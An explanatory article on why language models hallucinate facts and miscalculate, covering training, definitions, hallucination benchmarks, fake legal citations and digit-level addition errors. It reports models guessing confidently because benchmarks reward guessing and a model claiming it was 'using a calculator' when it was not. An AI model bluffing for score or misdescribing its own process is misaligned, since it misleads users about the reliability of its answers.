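# Hallucination and arithmetic errors in AI assistants: when to keep a language model away from calculations and summaries

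## What language models get wrong, and the terms for it

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is plausible output that is false or unsupported and that a program presents as fact. People mostly use the term for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. An assistant may confidently give the wrong date of birth for a real person, or add a detail to a summary that isn't in the original document. Assistants also make arithmetic errors, and the wrong figure is often close enough to the right one that a reader may not notice. Anyone who builds a product on a language model therefore has to decide which tasks the model should do and what safeguards its output needs before someone relies on it.

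### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in units called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, or a group of one to three digits. The model uses all the text so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. The software can either take the most probable token every time or draw at random from the probable ones. Random drawing is one reason the same question can get different answers.

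The probabilities come from training, which OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes in two stages. First, the developer trains the model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Then human raters judge the model's outputs, and the developer adjusts it toward the ones they prefer. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) explains that the model learns its own strategies during training, which are encoded in the billions of computations behind each word, and that its developers do not understand most of these strategies.

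Nothing in this loop, by itself, looks up a fact or calculates a sum. Normcore Tech's *Why are we using LLMs as calculators?* (2024), a newsletter essay, illustrates this with "2+2". A calculator converts the key presses to binary numbers, stores them, and applies a built-in addition operation. A language model splits the characters into tokens, turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes those through its layers, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The model outputs "4" because training has made it by far the most likely next token. Training can also produce internal mechanisms that approximate addition, but they are not guaranteed to be exact.

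The essay then compares the process to a lookup in an enormous hash table, which is misleading. A hash table returns a stored entry or indicates that there is none, while a language model computes a full set of probabilities for the next token whatever the question. The model therefore produces an answer even when its training didn't supply one, unless "I don't know" is the more likely text.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, showed how much the likelihood of a text can affect a language model's performance on tasks where likelihood should be irrelevant. When they told GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, it correctly answered 622.4. When they told it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Both calculations take the same steps, but the first formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and appears all over the internet, while the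 second has no special use. GPT-4 showed the same effect when reversing a list of words, succeeding 97% of the time if the correct result was a probable sentence and 53% of the time if it was an improbable one.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a statistical account that traces errors to fitting a model to the patterns of language, regardless of the order in which it produces words. They caution against treating writing one token at a time as the root cause, noting that people also speak one word at a time.

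### Two senses of "hallucination"

Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *FaithBench*, a test of summaries, that researchers use "hallucination" in two senses. It can mean output that is false about the world, or output that departs from a text the model was supposed to work from. It helps to have a separate name for each.

A factuality error is a statement that is false about the world. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, for the birthday of their lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

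A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts, or is not supported by, the source the model was given. Bao and colleagues give the example of a passage that states that water has a smell and a summary that describes water as odorless. The summary is true but unfaithful. A summary can also be faithful but false, if it accurately repeats a mistake in its source. The distinction matters to designers because checking a summary for faithfulness requires only the source document, while checking an answer for factuality requires evidence from outside the conversation, which the checker may not have.

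Researchers use several other names for roughly this distinction, and their definitions differ. In 2023, OpenAI distinguished "open-domain" hallucinations (false information about the world, not tied to a particular source) from "closed-domain" ones (material that was not in the text supplied). Others use "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". Kalai and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality, while Bao and colleagues define it as a claim that is neither supported by the passage nor true. OpenAI's own usage has also changed. Its 2023 definition covered content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources", whereas its *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a model confidently generating an answer that isn't true. The odorless water would count under the older definition but not the newer one. A published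 hallucination figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Some writers reject the term "hallucination" because, they argue, it means a false perception and a language model perceives nothing. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote to its GPT-4 report that the term may suggest a humanlike mind and give people a wrong picture of how the model learns. The usual alternative is "confabulation", which psychologists use for filling gaps in memory with invented material without intending to deceive. OpenAI once advised developers that a model without room to work out a hard problem may "confabulate an incorrect guess", in a passage that a user quoted in the forum thread *Call me crazy but is this thing just unusable for data?*. "Confabulation" is arguably the better fit, but psychologists coined it for people too, and "hallucination" is the word most readers will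 meet.

A wrong total is a factuality error because it is a false statement presented as fact. In a summary of a sales report, it may also be a faithfulness error. Arithmetic still deserves separate treatment because ordinary software can compute the right answer, a remedy that most factual questions lack.

### GPT-4 and the rule about numbers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it named unreliability as the model's most important limitation. The company said that GPT-4 "hallucinates" facts, makes reasoning errors, and can be confidently wrong without double-checking its work. On a test built around tempting falsehoods, GPT-4 avoided common sayings but could still miss details, such as the fact that Elvis Presley was not the son of an actor. Guzman (2023) put the same caveat in a headline, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*.

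On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 nonetheless scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding open-domain hallucinations, and 29 points higher at avoiding closed-domain ones. OpenAI also warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because people who find a model right on familiar subjects will trust it on unfamiliar ones too.

Early testers found that GPT-4's arithmetic was uneven. Two days after its release, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?*, tested it through its chat interface. Their test had 401 expressions, from single-digit addition to logarithms. Because OpenAI limited the number of requests, they gave GPT-4 only the groups of problems on which the older ChatGPT had made mistakes. They presumably counted the rest as correct in its overall score of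 about 84%. GPT-4 got 99% of the additions and subtractions right, but none of the multiplications of whole numbers up to 100,000.

The wrong products were close to the correct ones. Yuan and colleagues give an example from ChatGPT, which failed on the same group of problems in a similar way. It gave 71,786 × 21,638 as 1,551,402,068; the correct figure is 1,553,305,468. The answer has the right size, first three digits and last two digits, so a person skimming a spreadsheet would have no reason to question it. On some logarithms GPT-4 wrote that it was "using a calculator", which the researchers were careful to describe as a message the model had generated.

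Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) found in *Faith and Fate* that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and that its accuracy fell toward zero as the numbers grew. In *Response for mathematical request*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user advised treating any calculation from a GPT model as wrong by default and using a calculator instead.

In May 2023, a team at GitHub, the code-hosting company, published a way to reduce calculation errors that many others also adopted. GitHub Next's *GPT-4 with Calc* starts from the observation that language models are weak at calculating but good at writing code that calculates. The team had GPT-4 write a short piece of Python for each question, ran the code, and gave the results back to the model to put into words. The error rate fell from about half to zero on 153 raw calculations, but only from 30% to 20% on ten date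 problems. The team wrote these small test sets itself, partly to find where the method stopped working, so the results are better evidence that the method reduces errors than of how much it reduces them.

Results like these led to the rule of thumb that the model should write the prose and code should handle the numbers. The rule is good but harder to apply than it sounds. In one of GitHub Next's own examples, GPT-4 compared two retailers' results and wrote that Gap's sales had shown a larger relative increase, at 2%, than lululemon's, at 28%. The mistake is in the word "larger", so a product that sends only additions and multiplications to code would miss it.

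### What has changed by December 2026

Assistants now routinely reason at length before they answer. The model writes out intermediate steps, and because each new token depends on all the text before it, later steps can build on earlier ones. *Call me crazy but is this thing just unusable for data?* quotes advice that illustrates this with 13 × 17. Few people can produce the answer at once, but most can reach it by adding 130 + 70 + 21. Assistants also routinely make tool calls, which are structured requests that run other software, such as a calculator or a database query.

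In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) point out that language models have won medals at international mathematics competitions and helped mathematicians solve open problems, yet still make mistakes when adding two numbers. The researchers gave several models from leading developers pairs of random numbers to add, with 100 pairs at every length from one digit to 100, and asked for only the answer. Accuracy dropped well below 100% as the numbers grew for every model that couldn't run code, and most of these models already made a noticeable share of errors at 20 digits. Few invoices contain 20-digit numbers, so the experiment is more useful for understanding how models work than for estimating the error rate in a typical product. But the researchers also report occasional failures on two- and three-digit sums, which are common on invoices.

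Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, surveyed a much wider range of tasks and likewise found failures in seemingly simple situations. They cite work that partly attributes these failures to next-token training, which favours completing a familiar pattern over working a problem through. Models now make up facts less often than they used to. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, but called the problem stubbornly hard to solve fully, and the models of late 2026 still sometimes guess when they have no good basis for an answer.

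### The model and the assistant

The language model is the program that turns text into probabilities for the next token. The assistant is the whole product that a person uses, including the model, its instructions, its tools, the interface and any checks the designer has added. OpenAI made a similar distinction in its safety report on GPT-4, where it often analysed a "system" that included usage policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model.

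Bie and colleagues tested one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with and without code execution. Without it, the model lost accuracy on long additions, as the others did. With it, the model usually wrote a short Python script to compute the sum, which removed most of its addition errors. The remaining errors occurred when the model did not use the tool or when it copied the tool's answer incorrectly, which was a small new source of error.

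The distinction matters because most product teams cannot retrain the model they use, but they can change nearly everything around it. It also affects how to read test results. A score for a model without tools may understate how well an assistant with a calculator performs, and a score for an assistant with tools may overstate how well a product performs when it calls the same model without them.

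When OpenAI released GPT-4, it advised developers to match their precautions to the use, and gave as examples human review, grounding in additional context, and avoiding high-stakes uses altogether. Together with the builders' rule about numbers, this advice gives a designer four options. The first is to withhold the task from the model, so that the assistant declines it or refers the person to someone qualified. The second is to give the task to deterministic code, ordinary software that always returns the same result for the same input, and have the model only interpret the request and word the reply. The third is grounding, which makes the answer depend on supplied documents or data instead of the model's memory. The fourth is to let the model do the work and have a person or another program check the result before anyone relies on it.

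## Why models make up facts, and how often

To choose among these options, a designer needs to know which questions a language model is likely to answer with made-up facts, and how often. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular assistants, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a title that sounded right for a computer scientist, but all three titles were wrong, as were the years. Only ChatGPT named the right university, Carnegie Mellon; DeepSeek named Harvard and Llama named MIT.

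Kalai and three co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, trace made-up facts to both stages of training. Pretraining, the first stage, produces a base model that makes errors even if every sentence in its training text is true. Post-training, the second stage, is supposed to remove these errors, but the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing.

### Writing true text is at least as hard as recognizing it

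The argument begins with deciding whether a text is valid, a task that looks easier than writing one. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the texts are valid and drawn from the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random from E, the set of all plausible errors. Any language model can be used for this test because it assigns a probability to every text. A text is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in E, and as an error otherwise.

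A model that does badly on this test must also write errors. Suppose it accepts a false text. Then it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, so it will write that falsehood at least that often. Now suppose it rejects some true texts, meaning that it gives them too little probability. Its probabilities still have to add up to one, and if the model is well calibrated (explained below), the missing share goes mostly to other texts with low probabilities, nearly all of which are errors. Each half of the test contributes only half of the overall score, so the error rate in writing comes out at roughly twice the error rate in classifying:

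error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid texts, and |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. A question about a birthday has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so this term lowers the bound by about half a percentage point.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from real frequencies. It is the difference between the shares of real text and of the model's own output that the model would accept. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps δ small. If the two shares differed, scaling the accepted texts' probabilities up or down would improve the training score, so training tends to close the gap. They also cite OpenAI's data showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning.

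The formula gives a sensible result in an extreme case. If a model has no information about a group of birthdays, it can only classify them by chance and gets half of them wrong. The bound is then close to 100%, as expected from a program that picks dates at random.

The argument is useful because statisticians already know a lot about why classifiers fail, and the same causes apply to language models. One cause is a model that is badly suited to the task. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly found one. Another cause is false training text, which a model may simply repeat. Better models and cleaner data can reduce these errors, but they don't help when the training text doesn't contain the fact.

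### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out facts it hasn't seen if they follow a pattern, but knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help anyone work out the next one. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary. They derive a lower bound on a model's error rate for these facts from the singleton rate, the share of training examples that are the only one to answer a particular question. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong.

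The bound depends on singletons, the facts that the model has seen exactly once, because they help estimate how many facts it hasn't seen. This uses Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. Suppose a collection of text mentions birthdays a million times, and 200,000 of those mentions are the only one for that person. With so many one-off mentions, the text has probably missed many other people's birthdays altogether. Turing's method estimates that about a fifth of further mentions would concern someone new, and the model has no information about those people's birthdays.

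The 20% figure is a simplification that holds only for very large amounts of data. The full theorem subtracts the small terms mentioned earlier and a correction of (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples and perfect calibration, a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With a billion examples, that minimum rises to about 19%. The paper also proves that a calibrated model can achieve an error rate close to the singleton rate, so the bound can't be raised much.

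The theorem applies to an idealized model of facts, each of which has one correct answer chosen at random. Still, designers can use it to sort questions by how often the answers appear in training data. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many places. They are more likely to be wrong about the birthday of someone who appears only in one local obituary, and presumably about the part numbers, minor court cases and staff names that people ask workplace assistants about.

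### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training does teach models, to some extent, to say "I don't know" to such questions, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the tests developers use to measure progress reward guessing. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so a model scores higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know", however unsure it is.

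"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares models that guess to students who bluff in exams. If two models know the same facts, but one admits when it doesn't know an answer and the other always guesses, the second will score higher on nearly every leaderboard. A developer who picks the version with the best scores will then release the one that guesses. The paper looked at ten popular tests and found that nine graded answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading guide could still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contained a hallucination.

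This part of the account is less certain than the first. The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but the claim that such scores explain how released models behave rests on an argument about developers' incentives. A proper test would be to train otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess. The account does explain why adding a few specialized hallucination tests may change little if the main tests still reward guessing.

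Training that scores answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing in assistants that can search. Search supplies facts the model lacks, but the model may still guess when the search finds nothing useful.

### A score that makes "I don't know" worthwhile

Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model the size of the penalty. Each test question would include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold t, which they call a confidence target. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

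It takes only a little algebra to see why the penalty has this form. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is greater than t and negative when it is less, so answering beats abstaining only above the threshold. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1.0 points from answering and should abstain. A model that is 95% sure can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = +0.5 points and should answer. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and at t = 0 there is no penalty, which gives the usual right-or-wrong scoring. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper prints 2, which is a slip.)

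Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties like this for decades. The less familiar part of the proposal is to state the threshold t in the question, and to do this in mainstream tests such as the programming test SWE-bench. When the penalty is hidden, some penalties favor cautious models and others favor bold ones, so developers can keep arguing about which penalty is fair. When the threshold is stated, the same model can be bold if t is low and cautious if it is high.

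A designer could put a similar instruction into an assistant, with a threshold based on how much harm a mistake would do in that product. But relying on the instruction alone would be unwise. DeepSeek-V3 gave its three wrong birthdays even though the researchers told it to answer only if it knew, and they leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to a stated threshold.

### Whether hallucination is unavoidable

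In 2024, Xu and colleagues argued that hallucination is inevitable in any language model, so no remedy can fully work. Their proof treats a model as a computable function that should match a second function, which gives the correct answers, and counts any mismatch as a hallucination. For any list of models that a computer could generate, they construct a function of correct answers that every model on the list fails to match on at least one input.

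Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They point out that one can easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. This is consistent with their bound because the system's output doesn't resemble ordinary text, so it isn't calibrated in the required sense and δ is large. Only the pretraining objective pushes a model toward calibration, and post-training can move it away again.

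The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they count different things as failures. Taken literally, Xu and colleagues' definition makes "I don't know" a failure whenever a right answer exists. They are right that a model can't answer everything correctly. For a product, it is more useful to ask whether a model can avoid stating falsehoods, and on that question the reply is convincing.

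But the database with a calculator would make a poor assistant. Kalai and colleagues cite other theoretical work which finds that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or leave out some valid text. So having an assistant answer less can always make it safer. How much knowledge it has to give up in return has to be measured, and by late 2026 there are some good measurements.

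### How often current models guess

The most useful figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models. In November 2025 it launched AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall, because it thought, like Kalai and his co-authors, that existing tests encouraged guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as business, health, law and software engineering. The original had 6,000. Another language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted.

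Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect, partial and unattempted ones. A rate of 59% means that, of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 59% and mostly abstained on the rest. The rate is not the share of all the model's answers that are false.

The rates in the table come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), except those for the two GPT-6.2 models, which come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers.

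| Model | Developer | Effort setting | Published (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 17 November | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | maximum | 17 November | 55% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | maximum | 28 October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | high | 28 October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | high | 28 October | 4% |

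These are all among the most capable models available, yet their rates differ by a factor of almost fifteen. This suggests that how much a model guesses depends on how its developer trains it, and that frequent guessing is not inherent to the technology. We can't tell from the figures which part of the training makes the difference.

Hallucination rates don't reliably fall as models improve, so a team that switches to a newer model can't assume it will guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI's newest flagship scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index of ability, but its hallucination rate was also nine points higher.

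The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model on the original set. A month later, the model's rate was 4% on a revised set, from which the firm had removed the questions it had made public and those that had become too easy. The firm warns against comparing scores across versions. For the same reason, a product team shouldn't expect the published rate on its own users' questions, and should test the model on a sample of them.

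### What the rate leaves out

A model with a low hallucination rate may answer few questions. Imagine two models that each take a 100-question test. The bold model gets 60 right and 24 wrong and abstains on 16. Its hallucination rate is 60%, because it gave wrong answers to 24 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. The cautious model gets 40 right and 6 wrong and abstains on 54, so its rate is 6 out of 60, or 10%. By this measure the bold model looks six times worse. But users mostly care about the answers they see, and 29% of the bold model's answers are wrong, compared with 13% of the cautious model's. The cautious model's error rate is still about half the bold model's, though it leaves more than half the questions unanswered.

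Which of them is preferable depends on the cost of a wrong answer, and the confidence targets make it possible to work this out:

| Confidence target | Cost of a wrong answer | Bold model's score | Cautious model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 60 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 1 point | 36 | 34 |
| 0.75 | 3 points | −12 | 22 |
| 0.9 | 9 points | −156 | −14 |

If there is no penalty for mistakes, the bold model scores much higher. If a mistake loses as many points as a right answer gains, the two models score almost the same, and with a 3-point penalty the cautious model is clearly ahead. In the last row both scores are negative, so a system that declined every question would do better than either model. A later section covers how a team should set the penalty for its own product.

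Artificial Analysis found a very similar pattern in real models in September 2026. On the original question set, GPT-6 Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 51%, while Gemini 4 Argon answered 50% correctly with a rate of 15%. Astra therefore gave about 19 wrong answers per 100 questions and Argon 7 or 8. The two models nearly tied on the firm's net score, with 43 for Astra and 42 for Argon. This score adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5.

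A cautious model doesn't always lose this many correct answers. On the revised questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% correctly, ten points more than Argon, and its rate was still only 11%. It gave about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 2 for Argon. Claude Opus 5.5's published scores imply that it got about 65 right and 17 wrong. Carbon therefore gave about seven fewer correct answers than Opus and about twelve fewer wrong ones, which most product teams would consider a good trade.

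Even these fuller figures come from short questions, each with a single answer. An assistant asked to write a biography may make twenty factual claims. If each has a 98% chance of being right and the mistakes are independent, about a third of such biographies will contain at least one error. The test also measures what a model can recall, so measuring how faithfully it summarizes a document requires separate tests.

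### Invented citations in courts and consultancy reports

Legal citations are close to a worst case for a language model. Its training text contains many examples of their strict format, so it can produce a correctly formatted citation for any topic. But the names, year and page number of a minor case are arbitrary facts that may appear in that text once or not at all.

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made this problem famous. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two of the passenger's lawyers and their firm $5,000. They had filed a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, and stood by them after the court questioned whether they existed.

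Such filings continue despite better models and three years of publicity. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) recorded the hundredth suspected or confirmed case in the United Kingdom on 28 October 2026. In a separate search of published judgments, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales this year with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge.

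These counts are evidence that the harm is real and continuing, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and got right, or how many invented citations went unnoticed. The counts also mix different problems. In one of the Bureau's cases, a police officer told Microsoft's Copilot to turn a transcript of a mother's interviews into the most "tear-jerking" statement it could. The judges condemned this, but the fault lay in the officer's request, which would have been wrong even if every fact in the statement were true.

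AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves who filed hallucinated material had most often used general chatbots. Lawyers can repeat the mistake even after being caught. In a June 2026 case described in Masnick's *ai hallucinations*, lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, were caught citing fake cases and then filed a corrected brief containing more of them.

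Consultants have made the same mistake in work for governments. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of a contract worth about A$440,000 for a report on the country's welfare compliance system. An academic had noticed that the report cited research that did not exist, and the report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In a corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that its staff had used GPT-4o in preparing the report.

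## Why models miscalculate

When a model invents a citation, it usually lacks the fact it needs. A wrong sum is more surprising, because the question contains all the numbers and the training text repeatedly explains how to add. Yet every model that Bie and colleagues at Google tested without code execution became less accurate as the numbers grew. Their paper is a good starting point for understanding these errors because it sorts the wrong answers by the kind of mistake that caused them.

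### Misaligned numbers and wrong carries

The test used pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long, and the marking was generous. The researchers ignored commas, and if a reply contained several numbers, they marked the one closest to the correct sum. When the sum was 1234, the reply "Maybe the answer is 1234, but really it is 9999" counted as correct. They also tried other prompts and found none that helped much. The wording of the prompts and the format of the replies therefore probably caused few of the errors.

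Most of the errors were of two types, which a short sum can illustrate:

```
   4,728
 + 1,364
 -------
   6,092
```

Working from the right, 8 + 4 makes 12, so we write 2 and carry 1. In the tens column, 2 + 6 + 1 makes 9, just too small to carry. In the hundreds column, 7 + 3 makes 10, just large enough. Bie and colleagues found that models are especially likely to go wrong at columns like the last two, and call the mistakes close carry errors. The correct answer is 6,092, but a model that wrongly carries from the 9 gives 6,192, and one that fails to carry from the 10 gives 5,092.

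The other type is misalignment, where the model adds digits from different columns, as if one number had shifted sideways. For example, if 4,728 shifts one place to the left, 4,728 + 1,364 becomes 47,280 + 1,364 = 48,644. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned only if at least its first six digits matched a shifted sum. A random answer would match about 0.002% of the time.

| Model | Share of its errors that are one of these types | More common type | Digits per token |
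|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | close carry | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | misalignment | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | misalignment | 1 |

These are shares of each model's errors, not error rates. More than a third of GPT-5's errors fit neither description. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% longer than the correct sum and sometimes had thousands of digits.

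A misaligned answer is usually wrong in most of its digits, so someone who knows roughly what to expect has a good chance of noticing. A close carry error often changes only a digit or two, and how much that matters depends on the column. If the correct answer is 6,092, an answer of 6,192 is 1.6% too high and an answer of 5,092 is 16% too low.

Carries are hard for a model partly because it writes numbers from left to right. People add from the right, so they know each carry by the time they need it. A model that writes only the answer has to start with the leftmost digit, which may depend on carries from columns it hasn't written yet.

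### How tokens affect addition

The way a model splits numbers into tokens also affects its accuracy. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that does the splitting, groups digits in threes from the left. It turns 4728136 into "472", "813" and "6", whereas people group from the right and write 4,728,136. If a number's length in digits is a multiple of three, no short token is left over. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate at those lengths, and the difference was clearest for longer numbers.

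Misalignment errors followed a similar three-digit pattern in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also use tokens of up to three digits. When these two models misaligned a sum, they most often shifted a number by three places, the width of a full token. The Gemini models and Gemma 3, Google's open-weight model, appear to use a separate token for each digit. Their misalignment errors did not follow the three-digit pattern, and they most often shifted a number by one place.

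This is good evidence that tokens influence where the errors fall, but not that single-digit tokens are better. The models that used them made more misalignment errors overall, so longer tokens may help if they are all the same length. A product team can't change a model's tokenizer, but it can change how it writes numbers in the prompt. Bie and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-4 added more accurately when separators made it group digits from the right.

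Tokens may also explain why models sometimes make the well-known mistake of saying that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Ni (2026) argues in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey with its own tests, that this happens because the digits after the decimal point become the tokens "11" and "9", and 11 is the larger number.

### How small error rates add up

Bie and colleagues also asked whether close carry errors occur independently of one another. Suppose that a model has the same probability p of going wrong at every close carry, whatever happened at the others. It then gets a sum with n close carries right with probability:

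(1 − p)ⁿ

In a random sum, about a fifth of the columns add up to 9 or 10, so a 20-digit sum has about four of these close carries. If the model gets each one wrong with probability p = 1%, it gets 0.99⁴ = 96.1% of 20-digit sums right. A 75-digit sum has about 15 close carries, so accuracy falls to 86.0%.

To test the idea, the researchers took sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first mistake. The counts were often near the formula's predictions, especially for Gemma 3 27B.

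The same logic applies to a long column of ordinary figures. Totaling 30 figures takes 29 additions. If a model gets each addition right 99.9% of the time (an illustrative rate), 97.1% of its totals will be right (0.999²⁹). A company that sends 1,000 invoices a month, each with 30 figures to total, would send about 29 with the wrong total. To get 99.9% of the totals right, the model could make only about one mistake in every 29,000 additions.

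But the formula is only a rough guide. Bie and colleagues fitted it only to sums that the model either got right or got wrong through a close carry, so it doesn't cover misalignment, the more common problem in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Several models also made fewer mistakes than predicted at the last close carry, near the right-hand end of the number.

Another problem is that p varies from column to column. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. For each digit of the answer, they calculated a "carry potential", which measures how close the columns to its right came to producing another carry. In the example above, the hundreds digit depends on whether 28 + 64 reaches 100. The sum is 92, so the carry potential is 0.92, and the actual carry is the whole-number part, 0.

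The model's errors clustered where this potential was just above or below a whole number, and were rare halfway between. We would expect this pattern if the model estimated the potential with a small random error and then rounded down. Wen and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of that error at about 0.05. With an error of that size, a potential of 0.92 would cause a false carry about 5% of the time, while a potential of 0.5 would almost never cause one.

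A regular problem with many carries may be easier for a model than an irregular one with few. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested versions of a model, taken from three stages of post-training, on arithmetic with written-out working. They got 96.8% to 100% of the problems right when a carry ran through every digit, but 65.6% to 73.8% when the digits merely suggested a long chain of carries.

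### How a model adds numbers internally

Researchers have studied the internal computations of several models to learn how a program that predicts text can add at all, which the error patterns don't explain. Most of these models are fairly small and open-weight, so anyone can inspect them.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how three such models add two numbers between 0 and 99. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which can be pictured as four dials and a ruler. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers respectively, and the ruler gives the rough size. The dial that turns every 10 numbers gives the last digit, so it points the same way for 27 and 37.

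To add 27 and 58, the model combines their positions into the positions for 85, then converts these into a token. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare this to turning the hands of a clock. To check that the models use the helix, they replaced a number's internal representation with one reconstructed from the helix alone. The models still favored the right answer almost as strongly. But the researchers couldn't isolate the step that combines the two numbers, and they think one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, probably uses other methods as well.

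The dials seem to make addition more precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark tried to add using only a straight line fitted to the number representations of GPT-J, a 2021 model, and got less than 20% of sums below 100 right. GPT-J itself got more than 80% right.

More than 70% of GPT-J's wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10. The researchers concluded that the problem probably lies in converting the result into a token. The numbers 75, 85 and 95 have the same positions on the dials for 2, 5 and 10, so the model can easily confuse them. The researchers also tested whether missed carries were the cause, but answers 10 too low were no more likely when the last digits added up to 10 or more. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, Wen and colleagues found that the carry was the main weakness. The two models read numbers differently, and there may be no single cause for all models.

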